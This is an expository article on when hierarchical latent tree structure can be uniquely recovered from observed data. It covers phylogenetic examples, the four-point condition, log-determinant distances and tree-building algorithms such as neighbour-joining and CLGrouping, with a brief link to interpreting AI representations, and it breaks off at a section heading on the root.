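# When Hierarchical Latent Structure Can Be Uniquely Recovered from Observations Alone

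## Hidden hierarchies and what it means to recover one

A latent hierarchy is a set of unmeasured quantities, on several levels, that explains why measured quantities vary together. The family tree of living species is an example. Biologists use DNA from animals alive today to infer a branching history of ancestors whose DNA nobody has. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) presented near-complete genomes of six apes: chimpanzee, bonobo, gorilla, two species of orangutan, and the siamang, a gibbon. The researchers compared these genomes with human DNA. Using only sequences from the tips of the tree, they estimated that humans and chimpanzees separated 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, that gorillas had branched off 10.6 to 10.9 million years ago, and orangutans 18.2 to 19.6 million years ago.

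A program that learns from photographs faces the same kind of problem. It receives only pixels, and it can explain their regularities by modeling scenes as made up of objects and objects as made up of parts. *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a hidden variable for the scene "office", which explains why desks, monitors and computer mice tend to appear together. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of dogs, whose eyes and fur have correlated appearances because both depend on breed. The biologist and the program both observe only the bottom layer of the hierarchy. Sometimes only one hierarchy could have produced that layer. Sometimes many could have, and then no amount of data can identify the true one.

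### Latent tree models

An observed variable is a quantity whose values appear in the data, such as the base (A, C, G or T) at one position in the gorilla genome. A latent variable is a quantity in the model whose values never appear in the data, such as the base that an extinct ancestor carried at that position. The joint distribution of several variables gives the probability of every combination of their values, such as A in humans, A in chimpanzees and G in gorillas at the same position.

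A latent variable explains why observed variables are related by making them conditionally independent. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, gives the example of asking people in the street for the time. Their answers agree closely because they all depend on the standard time, not because people copy each other. For anyone who already knows the standard time, one person's answer doesn't help predict the next person's. Pearl's working definition of a hidden cause is a variable that, at any fixed value, leaves the visible variables independent of each other.

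A tree is a connected graph without cycles, so exactly one path joins any two of its nodes. A leaf is a node with a single neighbour. A root is a node chosen as the starting point, so that all edges lead away from it. The topology is the branching pattern, without edge lengths or other numbers. A tree with four leaves is called a quartet and has three possible fully branching topologies. The notation 12|34 stands for the one whose inner edge separates leaves 1 and 2 from leaves 3 and 4.

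A latent tree model is a probability model on a tree, with observed variables at the leaves and latent variables at the inner nodes. Write $x$ for the values at the leaves, $h$ for the values at the inner nodes, $y$ for all of them together, and $r$ for the root. Then

$$p(x,h)=p(y_r)\prod_{u\to v}p(y_v\mid y_u),\qquad p(x)=\sum_h p(x,h).$$

Roch (2012), in *Markov Models on Trees*, describes the DNA version as a sampling procedure. It first draws a base for the ancestor at the root. It then moves outwards, and at each edge draws the descendant's base from a transition matrix, a table with the probability of each new base for each old one. It repeats this independently for every position in the genome. Finally, it erases everything except the bases at the leaves, which corresponds to the sum over $h$, so the biologist has only the leaves to work from.

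Such a model is very restrictive, which is why it may be possible to recover it from observations. In a star, for example, one yes-or-no latent variable is connected to $n$ observed yes-or-no variables, called leaves. By Pearl's count, this model has $2n+1$ free parameters, while an unrestricted distribution over the leaves has $2^n-1$. With three leaves, both numbers are 7. With ten, they are 21 and 1,023. A distribution that comes from a tree with many leaves must therefore satisfy many relations that an arbitrary distribution would violate, and those relations differ from tree to tree.

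### Identifiability

Suppose the biologist knew the exact joint distribution of the leaves, with no sampling error, and asked whether it determines the tree. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, define the study of identifiability by this kind of hypothetical. Let $\theta$ stand for everything unknown about the model and $P_\theta$ for the resulting distribution of the observed variables. A class of models is identifiable if $P_\theta=P_{\theta'}$ implies $\theta=\theta'$. A single feature of $\theta$, such as the topology, is identifiable if any two models in the class that give the same distribution share that feature, even if they differ in other ways.

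Data can determine a hierarchy only among hierarchies of a certain class. Choi and colleagues point out that the topology is not identifiable if a latent variable may have any number of states. With $m$ yes-or-no observed variables, a star with a single latent variable at its centre can reproduce every possible distribution if that variable has $2^m$ states, one for each complete pattern of answers. No data could therefore rule out the star, even if they came from a richly branching tree. If all variables must instead have the same number of states, the topology becomes identifiable under some mild additional conditions. Kong and colleagues describe the same problem with concepts in images. Merging two neighbouring concepts into one, with a state for each pair of values, leaves the distribution of the images unchanged.

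What one hopes to recover also matters. *Latent tree models* (Zwiernik, 2017) separates three tasks: estimating the tree, estimating the numerical parameters on a known tree, and inferring the latent values in a single case. Biologists often care most about the tree. *The identifiability of tree topology for phylogenetic models* (Allman and Rhodes, 2005) adds that the other parameters, such as edge lengths, can't be defined without it.

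Latent values can stay uncertain even when the tree and all its probabilities are known. Suppose an ancestor had state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each of three descendants independently kept that state with probability 0.9. The descendants now have states 1, 1 and 0. This pattern has probability $0.9\times0.9\times0.1=0.081$ if the ancestor had state 1, and $0.1\times0.1\times0.9=0.009$ if it had state 0. By Bayes' rule, the ancestor had state 1 with probability 0.9. Reading more positions in the genome would improve the estimates of the tree and of the probability of keeping a state, but only data from more descendants would reduce the uncertainty about the ancestor's state at this position.

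### Equivalent models and exceptional parameters

An equivalence class is the set of models that give the same distribution of observations, so we cannot distinguish them using data. Some differences within a class are harmless, such as the names given to a latent variable's states. There are $r!$ ways to name $r$ states, and Allman and colleagues count a model as identifiable when this is the only ambiguity left.

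Other changes alter the graph but leave the observed distribution the same. Following Pearl, Choi and colleagues note that one can attach an extra latent variable to any node as a new leaf, or insert one in the middle of an edge. Theorists therefore consider only minimal trees, in which each latent variable has at least three neighbours and linked variables are neither independent nor perfect copies of each other. This is a convention about which member of the class to report, not evidence that the omitted variables don't exist. For example, an unbroken chain of ancestral populations lived between the orangutan split and the gorilla split, but a minimal tree shows only the points where lineages parted. The choice of root is also a convention, since Roch proves that any inner node can serve as the root without changing the distribution. Under the general model, one therefore recovers an unrooted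 tree.

Identifiability can also fail at isolated parameter values. Roch considers the quartets ab|cd and ac|bd, with yes-or-no variables and the same transition matrix on every edge. On either tree, the four leaves are independent if the matrix ignores the parent's state and all equal if it copies that state perfectly, so in both cases the leaves cannot show which tree produced them. A definition that tolerates no exceptions would therefore rule out most models in use, and *Phylogenomic Models from Tree Symmetries* (2023) calls the strict notion generally too strong for phylogenetics. The usual replacement is generic identifiability, which requires the observations to determine the model, up to finitely many alternatives, for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. Such a set takes up no volume in the space of parameters, as a curve takes up no area in a square, so parameters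 chosen "at random", in Allman and Rhodes's informal phrase, will fall outside it.

This weaker property is enough for most practical purposes. Allman and colleagues discuss mixtures of yes-or-no variables, which researchers had used for decades, for example to identify bacteria, even though theorists knew that these mixtures did not meet the strict definition. Their 2009 paper proves that the mixtures are generically identifiable once there are enough observed variables. The number that suffices grows only with the logarithm of the number of hidden classes.

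Generic identifiability has to be proved, because counting parameters cannot establish it. Allman and colleagues cite an example due to Goodman with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observed variables. The distributions this model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, although the model has 14 parameters and the space of all distributions has 15 dimensions. A typical distribution from the model therefore arises from infinitely many parameter values. Even when the exceptional parameters have measure zero, recovery can be difficult near them. For example, a transition matrix under which a variable barely depends on its parent is not exceptional, but it makes different trees produce nearly the same distribution.

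### Exact knowledge, finite data and wrong models

Among the shortcomings Pearl listed for his 1986 method were that it needed exact values for the correlations between leaves and that it worked only if a true tree existed. These shortcomings help separate three questions that people often confuse. Identifiability is about whether exact knowledge would determine the structure. The other two questions are whether a finite sample would determine it and whether a method still works when the model class is wrong.

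Recovering a hierarchy from finite samples requires a specific method. Steel (2015), in *A consistency lemma in statistical phylogenetics*, defines a tree reconstruction method as any rule that turns the frequencies of patterns at the leaves into one or more trees. A method is consistent if it converges to the true answer as the data grow without limit. For a tree, this means that the probability of a wrong topology goes to zero. Sample complexity is the number of independent observations a method needs to recover the structure with high probability. Consistency puts no bound on this number, so a consistent method can still do poorly on finite samples. Choi and colleagues describe the algorithm in Pearl's 1988 book this way. Pearl had already reported the reason in 1986, which is that the procedure adds leaves to the tree one by one and never corrects early mistakes, so small errors in the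 correlations can spoil the result.

Consistent estimation normally requires identifiability, because no method can converge to the true parameter value if other values produce the same distribution of observations. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, qualify this for models in which the distribution of the latent variables is unknown. They prove that exact identifiability fails almost everywhere, but that the indistinguishable models lie close together. With many observed variables, consistent estimation remains possible. To judge how much a failure of identifiability matters, one therefore also needs to know how far apart the indistinguishable models are.

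Misspecification means that the process that generated the data lies outside the class of models being fitted. Theorems about identifiability and consistency usually assume that it does not occur. Zwiernik considers this assumption reasonable for phylogenetics but not for data such as surveys in medicine and the social sciences, where methods that search for the best-scoring model tend to do better than methods that search for the "true" tree. Even in phylogenetics, the simplest model, which uses a single tree for all positions, can be false. Yoo and colleagues inferred incomplete lineage sorting for an average of 39.5% of the ape genome outside the sex chromosomes. In incomplete lineage sorting, genetic variants persist from one species split to the next, so a stretch of DNA can have a different branching history from the species that carry it. A single-tree model is misspecified for such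 data, and a proof that its tree is identifiable does not establish what the fitted tree will look like.

### From hidden causes to the concepts of AI systems

The oldest part of the theory concerns the simplest of these models, a star with one latent variable. Pearl credits Lazarsfeld with solving its equations for three binary variables. In a 2017 survey, Zwiernik dates the first tree models of this type in phylogenetics to about half a century earlier. According to Allman and Rhodes, most later proofs rest on a condition on distances between leaves that Buneman published in 1971. Pearl came to trees through a theory of how people invent causes to organise what they see. His 1986 paper called a distribution tree-decomposable if it comes from a tree with latent inner nodes, and proved that for binary variables the correlations between pairs of leaves determine the tree's topology.

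Later work has mostly removed restrictions, but it requires other conditions instead. Allman and Rhodes handled evolutionary models for which no suitable distance was known. Choi and colleagues allowed observed variables inside the tree as well as at its leaves, and fitted such trees to stock returns and to words in newsgroup posts. In causal discovery, the field that infers cause-and-effect graphs from data, researchers went beyond trees, at first often assuming that all influences are linear. Kong and colleagues allowed a discrete concept to have several parents and the observations to be continuous, as images are. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) uses observations from neighbouring moments in a time series to identify several layers of latent variables at once.

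The same question arises for the concepts of an AI system. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, ask whether the internal representations of an image generator match the concepts behind its training data or are merely effective for producing images. The quality of the pictures cannot answer this, because all members of an equivalence class produce the same pictures. They argue that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's internal activity into separate features, cannot answer it either, since these often lack theoretical guarantees and the reading of the features may be subjective. An identifiability theorem would provide a firmer basis for an answer. It would also help with ontology identification, the search for the parts of an AI system's world model that correspond to given human concepts. If the theorem holds for a class of models, any two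 learners in that class that match the same distribution have equivalent latent variables. But the network has to belong to the class, and training it to predict well does not ensure that.

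## How pairwise dependence between observations fixes a tree

Pearl's 1986 theorem shows that the correlations between pairs of leaves determine the whole topology of a binary latent tree. Ten leaves form only 45 pairs but allow 2,027,025 fully branching topologies. The pairs suffice because dependence weakens along a path regularly enough to be converted into a length. Recovering the tree is then like reconstructing a road network without loops from a table of distances between towns.

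### Correlations multiply along paths

Take a latent variable $H$ that lies between $X$ and $Y$ in the tree, so that $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $H$. Rescale all three to have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation of two variables is then the average of their product. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, the expected value of $X$ given $H$ is a linear function of $H$, namely $\rho_{XH}H$. The same is true of yes-or-no variables, since a straight line passes through any two points. Therefore

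$$\rho_{XY}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[X\mid H]\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid H]\big]=\rho_{XH}\,\rho_{HY}\,\mathbb{E}[H^2]=\rho_{XH}\,\rho_{HY}.$$

Repeating this step along a longer path gives the path-product formula. The correlation of any two leaves $i$ and $j$ is the product of the correlations on the edges between them. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\rho_{ij}=\prod_{(u,v)\in\mathrm{path}(i,j)}\rho_{uv},\qquad d_{ij}:=-\log|\rho_{ij}|=\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathrm{path}(i,j)}d_{uv}.$$

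Choi and colleagues call $d_{ij}$ the information distance. It is zero for perfectly correlated variables and grows without limit as the correlation approaches zero. A table of distances is a tree metric if some tree with nonnegative edge lengths has those distances as its path lengths. The derivation used only the linearity of the conditional expectations, so a version of it also covers models such as Poisson mixtures, as Zwiernik shows.

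### Four leaves

Consider the quartet 12|34. Let $a_1,\dots,a_4$ be the lengths of the edges at the leaves, $A$ their sum, and $e$ the length of the inner edge. The leaves can form two pairs in three ways. Adding the distances within the pairs gives

$$d_{12}+d_{34}=A,\qquad d_{13}+d_{24}=d_{14}+d_{23}=A+2e.$$

The paths from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4 do not cross the inner edge, but both paths in each of the other two pairings do. The smallest sum therefore identifies the topology, and the length of the inner edge is half the gap between that sum and the other two. In terms of correlations, the largest of $|\rho_{12}\rho_{34}|$, $|\rho_{13}\rho_{24}|$ and $|\rho_{14}\rho_{23}|$ identifies the topology. If all three are equal, the tree is a star.

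This differs from grouping the most similar leaves. Suppose the edges at leaves 1, 2, 3 and 4 have correlations 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, and the inner edge has correlation 0.8. Leaves 1 and 3 are then the most strongly correlated pair, at $0.9\times0.8\times0.9=0.648$. The siblings 1 and 2 have a correlation of only $0.9\times0.3=0.27$. Anyone who starts by joining the most similar pair will get the wrong tree, 13|24. The quartet test gives the right one:

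| Pairing | Product of correlations | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 34 | 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.0729 | 2.619 |
| 13 and 24 | 0.648 × 0.072 = 0.0467 | 3.065 |
| 14 and 23 | 0.216 × 0.216 = 0.0467 | 3.065 |

In biological terms, leaves 1 and 3 are species whose DNA has changed little since their lineages split off, and leaves 2 and 4 are species whose DNA has changed a lot. Species 1 and 3 look alike because both still resemble their ancestors. This similarity does not affect the test because each of the three sums contains all four leaf edges exactly once, so their lengths cancel when we compare the sums. The inner edge remains, and its length is $(3.065-2.619)/2=0.223=-\log 0.8$.

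The argument also runs in the other direction. Suppose we have six numbers $d_{ij}$ that obey the triangle inequality, and that $d_{12}+d_{34}\le d_{13}+d_{24}=d_{14}+d_{23}$. Set

$$e=\tfrac12(d_{13}+d_{24}-d_{12}-d_{34}),\qquad a_1=\tfrac12(d_{12}+d_{13}-d_{23}),\qquad a_3=\tfrac12(d_{34}+d_{13}-d_{14}),$$

with $a_2=d_{12}-a_1$ and $a_4=d_{34}-a_3$. None of these lengths is negative. They reproduce all six distances. For example, $a_1+e+a_3=\tfrac12(3d_{13}+d_{24}-d_{23}-d_{14})$, which equals $d_{13}$ because $d_{14}+d_{23}=d_{13}+d_{24}$. So four points fit on a tree exactly when the largest of the three sums occurs at least twice, and the lengths have no freedom left. This is what one would expect from counting, since a quartet has five edges and six distances, which leaves one equation for the distances to satisfy.

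### From quartets to larger trees

The four-point condition requires that, for every four leaves, the maximum of $d_{ij}+d_{kl}$, $d_{ik}+d_{jl}$ and $d_{il}+d_{jk}$ occurs at least twice. Leaves may repeat, and setting $k=l$ gives the triangle inequality. By Buneman's theorem, a table of distances on any finite set is a tree metric if and only if it satisfies this condition. Baldisserri (2014), in *Buneman's theorem for trees with exactly n vertices*, also credits the criterion to papers by Stotskii (1964) and Simões Pereira (1969). The tree is unique once one removes unlabelled nodes with only two neighbours. *On minimum spanning tree-like metric spaces* (2015) attributes this uniqueness result, which came about two decades after Buneman's, to Hendy.

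Uniqueness follows from the quartets. Cutting an edge of a tree divides its leaves into two sets, $A$ and $B$. This division is called a split and written $A|B$. The list of splits determines the tree. Roch proves in *Notes 5* (2012), from a lecture course on evolution, that two trees with the same quartets have the same splits. Suppose tree $T$ has the split $A|B$. Then $T$ groups any two leaves $a,a'$ from $A$ and any two leaves $b,b'$ from $B$ as $aa'|bb'$. Suppose another tree $T'$ has the same quartets but lacks this split. There are two possibilities.

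- Some split $A'|B'$ of $T'$ cuts across $A|B$, so that each of $A'$ and $B'$ contains leaves from both $A$ and $B$. Pick one leaf from each of the four overlaps. The two trees group these four leaves differently, which is a contradiction.
- No split of $T'$ cuts across $A|B$. Then $T'$ has a node at which every branch contains only leaves from $A$ or only leaves from $B$. There must be at least two branches of each kind, because otherwise a single edge would separate $A$ from $B$. Four leaves from four such branches form a star in $T'$ but a quartet $aa'|bb'$ in $T$, again a contradiction.

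The same notes turn this into a procedure that adds leaves one at a time. Suppose we add leaf 5 to the tree 12|34, and the distances give the further quartets 12|35, 12|45, 15|34 and 25|34. Any split of the five leaves must come from adding leaf 5 to one side of a split of the first four. The split 125|34 is kept because the three quartets it requires, 12|34, 15|34 and 25|34, are all present. The split 12|345 is kept for the same reason. The split 15|234 is rejected because it requires 15|23, but the distances give 12|35 for those four leaves. Leaf 5 therefore attaches to the inner edge of the four-leaf tree. Once the topology is known, the quartet formula gives the length of each inner edge, using two leaves that branch apart at one end of the edge and two that branch apart at the other.

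We still need to show that distances satisfying the condition always fit on some tree. Roch's *Notes 7* (2012) begins with the case in which joining the closest pair is correct because all leaves are equally far from a root, as they would be if the DNA of all living species had changed at the same constant rate. Such distances form an ultrametric: among any three leaves, the two largest distances are equal. The distances in the example above do not form an ultrametric, since those between leaves 1, 2 and 3 are 0.434, 1.309 and 1.532.

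In the general case, the paths from a reference leaf $r$ to leaves $x$ and $y$ share a segment of length $\tfrac12(d_{rx}+d_{ry}-d_{xy})$. Roch's *Notes 6* (2012) show that the four-point condition holds exactly when the negative of this length satisfies the ultrametric inequality for every choice of $r$. One can then safely join the pair with the longest shared path and repeat. With leaf 4 as the reference, leaves 1 and 2 share a path of length 1.427, whereas leaf 3 shares only 1.204 with either of them, so the procedure correctly joins 1 and 2. Similarity is therefore a sound basis for grouping leaves if it is measured by shared path length rather than by distance.

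*Metric Testing* (2026) describes Buneman's theorem as a local-to-global result, since checking every set of four points determines whether the distances on the whole set fit a tree. This property is special to single trees. Pachter and Sturmfels conjectured a generalised four-point condition for several trees, where the distance between two points is the largest of their distances in the separate trees. Ashworth, Clarke and colleagues found counterexamples by computer in *The phylogenetic rank of a graph* (2026).

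### Variables with more than two states

DNA has four bases, and a single correlation cannot summarise how two four-state variables depend on each other. The table of their joint probabilities can. Let $P^{ij}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $x$ and column $y$ is the probability that variable $i$ has state $x$ and variable $j$ has state $y$. Let $P^{ii}$ be the diagonal matrix of the probabilities of variable $i$ alone. If $h$ lies between $i$ and $j$ in the tree, conditional independence gives

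$$P^{ij}=P^{ih}(P^{hh})^{-1}P^{hj}.$$

The determinant of a product of matrices is the product of their determinants. Hence the quantity

$$\tau_{ij}=\frac{\det P^{ij}}{\sqrt{\det P^{ii}\,\det P^{jj}}}$$

satisfies $\tau_{ij}=\tau_{ih}\tau_{hj}$ and multiplies along paths just as correlations do. For two states it is the correlation, since $\det P^{ij}$ is then the covariance and $\det P^{ii}$ the variance. Its absolute value never exceeds 1, and equals 1 only if each variable is an exact relabelling of the other. The log-determinant distance is $d_{ij}=-\log|\tau_{ij}|$, and everything above about quartets and larger trees applies to it unchanged.

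Steel (1994), in *Recovering a Tree from the Leaf Colourations It Generates*, proved the theorem for this general case, using a version of the distance without the denominator. Earlier results had required the transition matrices to have a particular form, or to come from one process of change with fixed relative rates across the whole tree. Steel allowed each edge its own arbitrary matrix, as long as the determinant is not 0, 1 or −1 and every state has positive probability at the root. The theorem also gives a version of the quartet test without logarithms: the paths from $i$ to $j$ and from $k$ to $l$ share no edge if and only if $\det P^{ik}\det P^{jl}=\det P^{il}\det P^{jk}$.

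A biologist therefore needs only the joint distribution of each pair of species to recover the tree. For ten species, these are 45 tables with 16 entries each, while the full distribution covers $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ patterns. Roch credits the identifiability proofs to Steel and to a 1996 paper by Chang. Chang also showed in that paper that pairs are not enough to recover the transition matrices, but triples are. In the time-reversible models common in biology, where evolution looks statistically the same forwards and backwards, the log-determinant distance between two species is, in suitable units, the total time separating them, weighted by the rate of change.

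If a binary variable's transition matrix has determinant 0, the variable is independent of its parent, but with three or more states, the determinant can be 0 even when the variable depends on its parent. In Zwiernik's example, a three-state variable has a transition matrix whose first two rows are equal and whose third row is different. The variable's distribution is therefore the same when its parent is in state 1 or 2, but different when its parent is in state 3. Similarly, a descendant's DNA base could depend only on whether the ancestral base was in the pair A and G or the pair C and T.

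Suppose the edge at leaf 1 of a quartet has such a matrix. Then $\tau_{12}$, $\tau_{13}$ and $\tau_{14}$ are all 0, so all three products in the quartet test are 0 and the test cannot place the leaf. On an inner edge of a larger tree, the same kind of matrix makes every distance from one side to the other infinite, so one can reconstruct each side from the distances but not find where they join. The tree may still be identifiable, because the joint distribution of more than two leaves can contain the missing information. The rank conditions used for hierarchies that are not trees can exploit some of it.

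### Why the tree must be minimal

The distances show why the uniqueness results apply to minimal trees. The first condition for minimality is that each latent variable has at least three neighbours. A latent variable with one neighbour lies on no path between two observed variables, so removing it changes no distance. A latent variable with two neighbours lies on such paths, but the distances depend only on the sum of its two edge lengths. In the example, the edge with correlation 0.3 at leaf 2 could equally be two edges with correlations 0.5 and 0.6. A latent variable with three neighbours is a point where paths diverge, and the distances determine its location.

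The second condition excludes edges that are deterministic or independent. A deterministic edge has length 0. If the inner edge of a quartet has length 0, then 12|34, 13|24 and 14|23 all collapse into the same star, and the distances cannot distinguish them. An independent edge has infinite length. It separates the tree into unrelated parts, and reattaching these parts at any point by another independent edge would not change the distribution of the leaves.

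*Incomplete graphical model inference via latent tree aggregation* (Robin, Ambroise and Robin, 2018) imposes a stronger restriction by also forbidding edges between two latent variables. This restriction is needed to read the tree off the marginal graph, which records only which pairs of observed variables remain dependent given all the other observed ones. In the star and all three quartets, this graph connects every leaf to every other, so it cannot distinguish them. The sizes of the correlations, however, are enough to recover the edge between two latent variables in the quartet example.

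Distances can also show that a tree needs a latent variable. Suppose three variables have a correlation of 0.25 with each other. If they were the only nodes in the tree, they would form a chain, and the correlation between its ends would be $0.25\times0.25=0.0625$. A latent variable joined to each of the three by an edge of 0.5 reproduces the observed correlations exactly. *On minimum spanning tree-like metric spaces* makes the same point with a set of points at equal distances, which satisfies the four-point condition but becomes a tree only after one adds a vertex. Baldisserri gives the full criterion for doing without extra vertices. It requires, for instance, that if the three sums for four points are equal, one of the observed points lies at the centre of their star. Inferring a latent variable this way assumes that the model is a tree. Without that assumption, direct connections among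 all three variables would explain the correlations just as well.

### Algorithms that build the tree from distances

The proofs suggest a method of determining every quartet and assembling the results. But when distances are estimated from data, some quartets will be wrong and may contradict each other. As Choi and colleagues point out, finding the tree that agrees with the most quartets is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. Finding the tree with the highest likelihood is also NP-hard. Practical methods instead work directly on the table of distances. They are guaranteed to return the correct tree if the distances are exact. Estimated distances converge to the true ones as data accumulate, so these methods are normally consistent.

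Neighbour-joining, which Saitou and Nei published in 1987, is the most popular of these methods in phylogenetics. It repeatedly joins two nodes under a new latent parent, computes the parent's distances to the remaining nodes, and continues with the parent in place of the pair. To avoid the mistake of joining the most similar leaves, it corrects each distance for how remote the two nodes are from everything else. With $n$ nodes remaining, it joins the pair with the smallest value of

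$$Q_{ij}=(n-2)\,d_{ij}-\sum_k d_{ik}-\sum_k d_{jk}.$$

In the example, $Q_{12}$ and $Q_{34}$ are both −6.130, and the other four pairs have −5.684. Neighbour-joining therefore starts by joining a true pair of siblings, although leaves 1 and 3 are much closer together. With four leaves, $Q_{12}$ is $-(d_{13}+d_{14}+d_{23}+d_{24})$, so the rule reduces to the quartet test. For any number of leaves, neighbour-joining returns the correct tree from an exact tree metric, but it also returns a tree from any other input. Kalaghatgi and Lengauer (2017), in *Computing phylogenetic trees using topologically related minimum spanning trees*, describe it as a greedy search for a tree that is short by a weighted measure of total length.

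Recursive grouping, one of two algorithms by Choi and colleagues, explicitly tests whether two nodes are siblings. For nodes $i$ and $j$, it computes the difference $\Phi_{ijk}=d_{ik}-d_{jk}$ for every other node $k$. If $i$ and $j$ are leaves with the same parent, every path from them to another node goes through that parent, so the difference is the same for all $k$. In the example, the difference for leaves 1 and 2 is −1.099 measured from either leaf 3 or leaf 4. For leaves 1 and 3, it is −0.223 measured from leaf 2 and +0.223 measured from leaf 4, so they are not siblings. The test also detects observed variables inside the tree. If $\Phi_{ijk}$ equals $d_{ij}$ for every $k$, then $i$ is a leaf and $j$ is its parent.

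The algorithm then proceeds in rounds:

1. It sorts the current nodes into families by applying the test to every pair.
2. It adds a latent parent to each family that has no observed one.
3. It computes the distance from each child to a new parent $h$ as $d_{ih}=\tfrac12(d_{ij}+\Phi_{ijk})$, and from these the parent's distances to all other nodes.
4. It replaces each family by its parent and starts again, until one or two nodes are left.

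For leaf 1 in the example, the third step gives $\tfrac12(1.309-1.099)=0.105$, which corresponds to the correct edge correlation of 0.9. Choi and colleagues prove that recursive grouping recovers every minimal latent tree from exact distances. Its running time is at most proportional to $m^3$ times the tree's diameter, where $m$ is the number of observed variables. On long, chain-like trees, such as those of hidden Markov models, this bound grows as $m^4$.

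Their second algorithm, CLGrouping, reduces this computation by first identifying variables that are likely to be close to each other. It starts with a minimum spanning tree, which connects the observed variables directly with the smallest possible total length. If every node of the true tree were observed, the spanning tree would be the true tree. *A characterization of minimum spanning tree-like metric spaces* (2015) gives the exact conditions on the distances under which the two match. When there are latent nodes, the spanning tree is the true tree with each latent node merged into its nearest observed variable. To recover the latent nodes, CLGrouping visits each inner node of the spanning tree, runs recursive grouping or neighbour-joining on that node and its current neighbours, and puts the result back in place.

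In the example, the minimum spanning tree is the chain 2–1–3–4, with the close pair 1 and 3 in the middle. The algorithm first visits leaf 1 and replaces the set {1, 2, 3} by a star around a new latent node $h_1$. It then visits leaf 3, whose neighbours are now $h_1$ and leaf 4, and replaces these three by a star around $h_2$. The result is 12|34, with an inner edge between $h_1$ and $h_2$. For Gaussian variables and for symmetric discrete ones, the spanning tree is the same as the Chow–Liu tree, which is the best approximation to the data by a tree without latent variables. The algorithm takes its name from this tree. For other discrete variables the two trees can differ, and the algorithm must then use the spanning tree of the log-determinant distances.

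Choi and colleagues state that CLGrouping also recovers every minimal latent tree from exact distances. Kalaghatgi and Lengauer found an exception when they tried to implement it. If several spanning trees tie for the smallest length, the result can depend on which one the algorithm uses. Their counterexample is a quartet 12|34 with leaf edges of length 1, 1, 2 and 2 and an inner edge of length 1. Leaves 1 and 2 are 2 apart, and the other five distances are all 4. CLGrouping recovers the right tree if it uses the chain 2–1–3–4, but the equally short chain 3–1–2–4 leads to a star in which leaves 3 and 4 are 6 apart instead of 4.

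Such ties are common. In a tree with branch lengths in years, all living species are equally far from the root, so two sister species are equally far from every other species. Kalaghatgi and Lengauer took a published tree of the primate genera, computed its exact distances and generated 100 minimum spanning trees by breaking ties at random. In the worst case, the output of CLGrouping had a Robinson–Foulds distance of 0.4 from the true tree, which measures the share of splits that occur in only one of the two trees. They solve this by choosing an arbitrary order of the observed variables in advance and using it to break all ties. Latent nodes then merge with observed ones consistently, which restores the guarantee.

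## What the data leave open once the tree is known

The methods above return a topology and a length for every edge. A latent tree model also specifies the names and probabilities of each latent variable's states and, if the tree is rooted, the location of the root. The distribution of the leaves determines some of these, and the rest are matters of convention or require information from outside the data.

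### Signs and names

Take a star with one Gaussian latent variable $H$ and three leaves. Leaves 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.56, leaves 1 and 3 of 0.48, and leaves 2 and 3 of 0.42. Write $\rho_i$ for the correlation of leaf $i$ with $H$. By the path-product formula, $\rho_1\rho_2=0.56$, $\rho_1\rho_3=0.48$ and $\rho_2\rho_3=0.42$. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

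$$\rho_1^2=\frac{0.56\times0.48}{0.42}=0.64.$$

So $(\rho_1, \rho_2, \rho_3)$ is either $(0.8, 0.7, 0.6)$ or $(-0.8, -0.7, -0.6)$. The second solution replaces $H$ with $-H$. If the leaves are scores on three mathematics tests, $H$ is ability in one solution and lack of ability in the other, and both fit the scores equally well. The data don't determine the mean and variance of $H$ either, so researchers usually set them to 0 and 1.

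With only two leaves, the single equation $\rho_1\rho_2=0.56$ remains. Any $\rho_1$ between 0.56 and 1 solves it, including $\rho_1=1$, where $H$ is a copy of leaf 1. Three leaves are enough to determine the values of $\rho_i$, and some correlations among them rule out a star. For example, three variables can have correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, but no star can produce them because it would need $\rho_1^2=2.13$, which is above the maximum of 1.

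In a larger tree, each latent variable has its own sign. For discrete variables, the counterpart of flipping a sign is renaming the states, often called label swapping. If a tree has $k$ latent variables with $r$ states each, the states can be named in $(r!)^k$ ways. A fully branching tree of ten species has eight latent nodes, so with four DNA bases there are $24^8$, or about 110 billion, versions of the same model.

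The data leave more undetermined when latent variables have several continuous dimensions. *Phylogenetic latent space models for network data* (2025) describes the nodes of a network by latent features that vary along a tree by Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The tree and the rate of the motion are identifiable, but the features are identifiable only up to translation and rotation. Unlike renaming states, which leaves each state intact, a rotation mixes the features, so they cannot be interpreted individually.

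### Nodes with two neighbours

If all variables have the same number of states, removing a latent node with two neighbours preserves the joint distribution of the leaves as well as the distances between them, which the previous section covered. Suppose a yes-or-no state passes along two edges in a row, and each edge preserves it with probability 0.9. The state at the far end then agrees with the original with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$, the same as for a single edge that preserves the state with probability 0.82. A middle node with fewer states than its neighbours restricts their joint distribution. If a DNA base influences its descendant only through a two-state variable, their joint probability table has rank at most 2, whereas most single edges between them would give a higher rank.

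This limits what can be recovered from noisy measurements. *Robust estimation of tree structured models* (Casanellas, Garrote-López and Zwiernik, 2021) considers a tree in which every variable is measured with error. The true values are then latent, and each has its noisy measurement as an extra leaf. The true value of a variable at the end of the tree has only two neighbours, its own measurement and the next variable in the tree, so it is undetectable. One therefore cannot tell such a variable from the one it is attached to. A chain of four or more variables is recoverable up to swapping the last two at each end, which leaves four candidates. In a star of $d$ variables, any of the $d$ could be the centre.

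### The root

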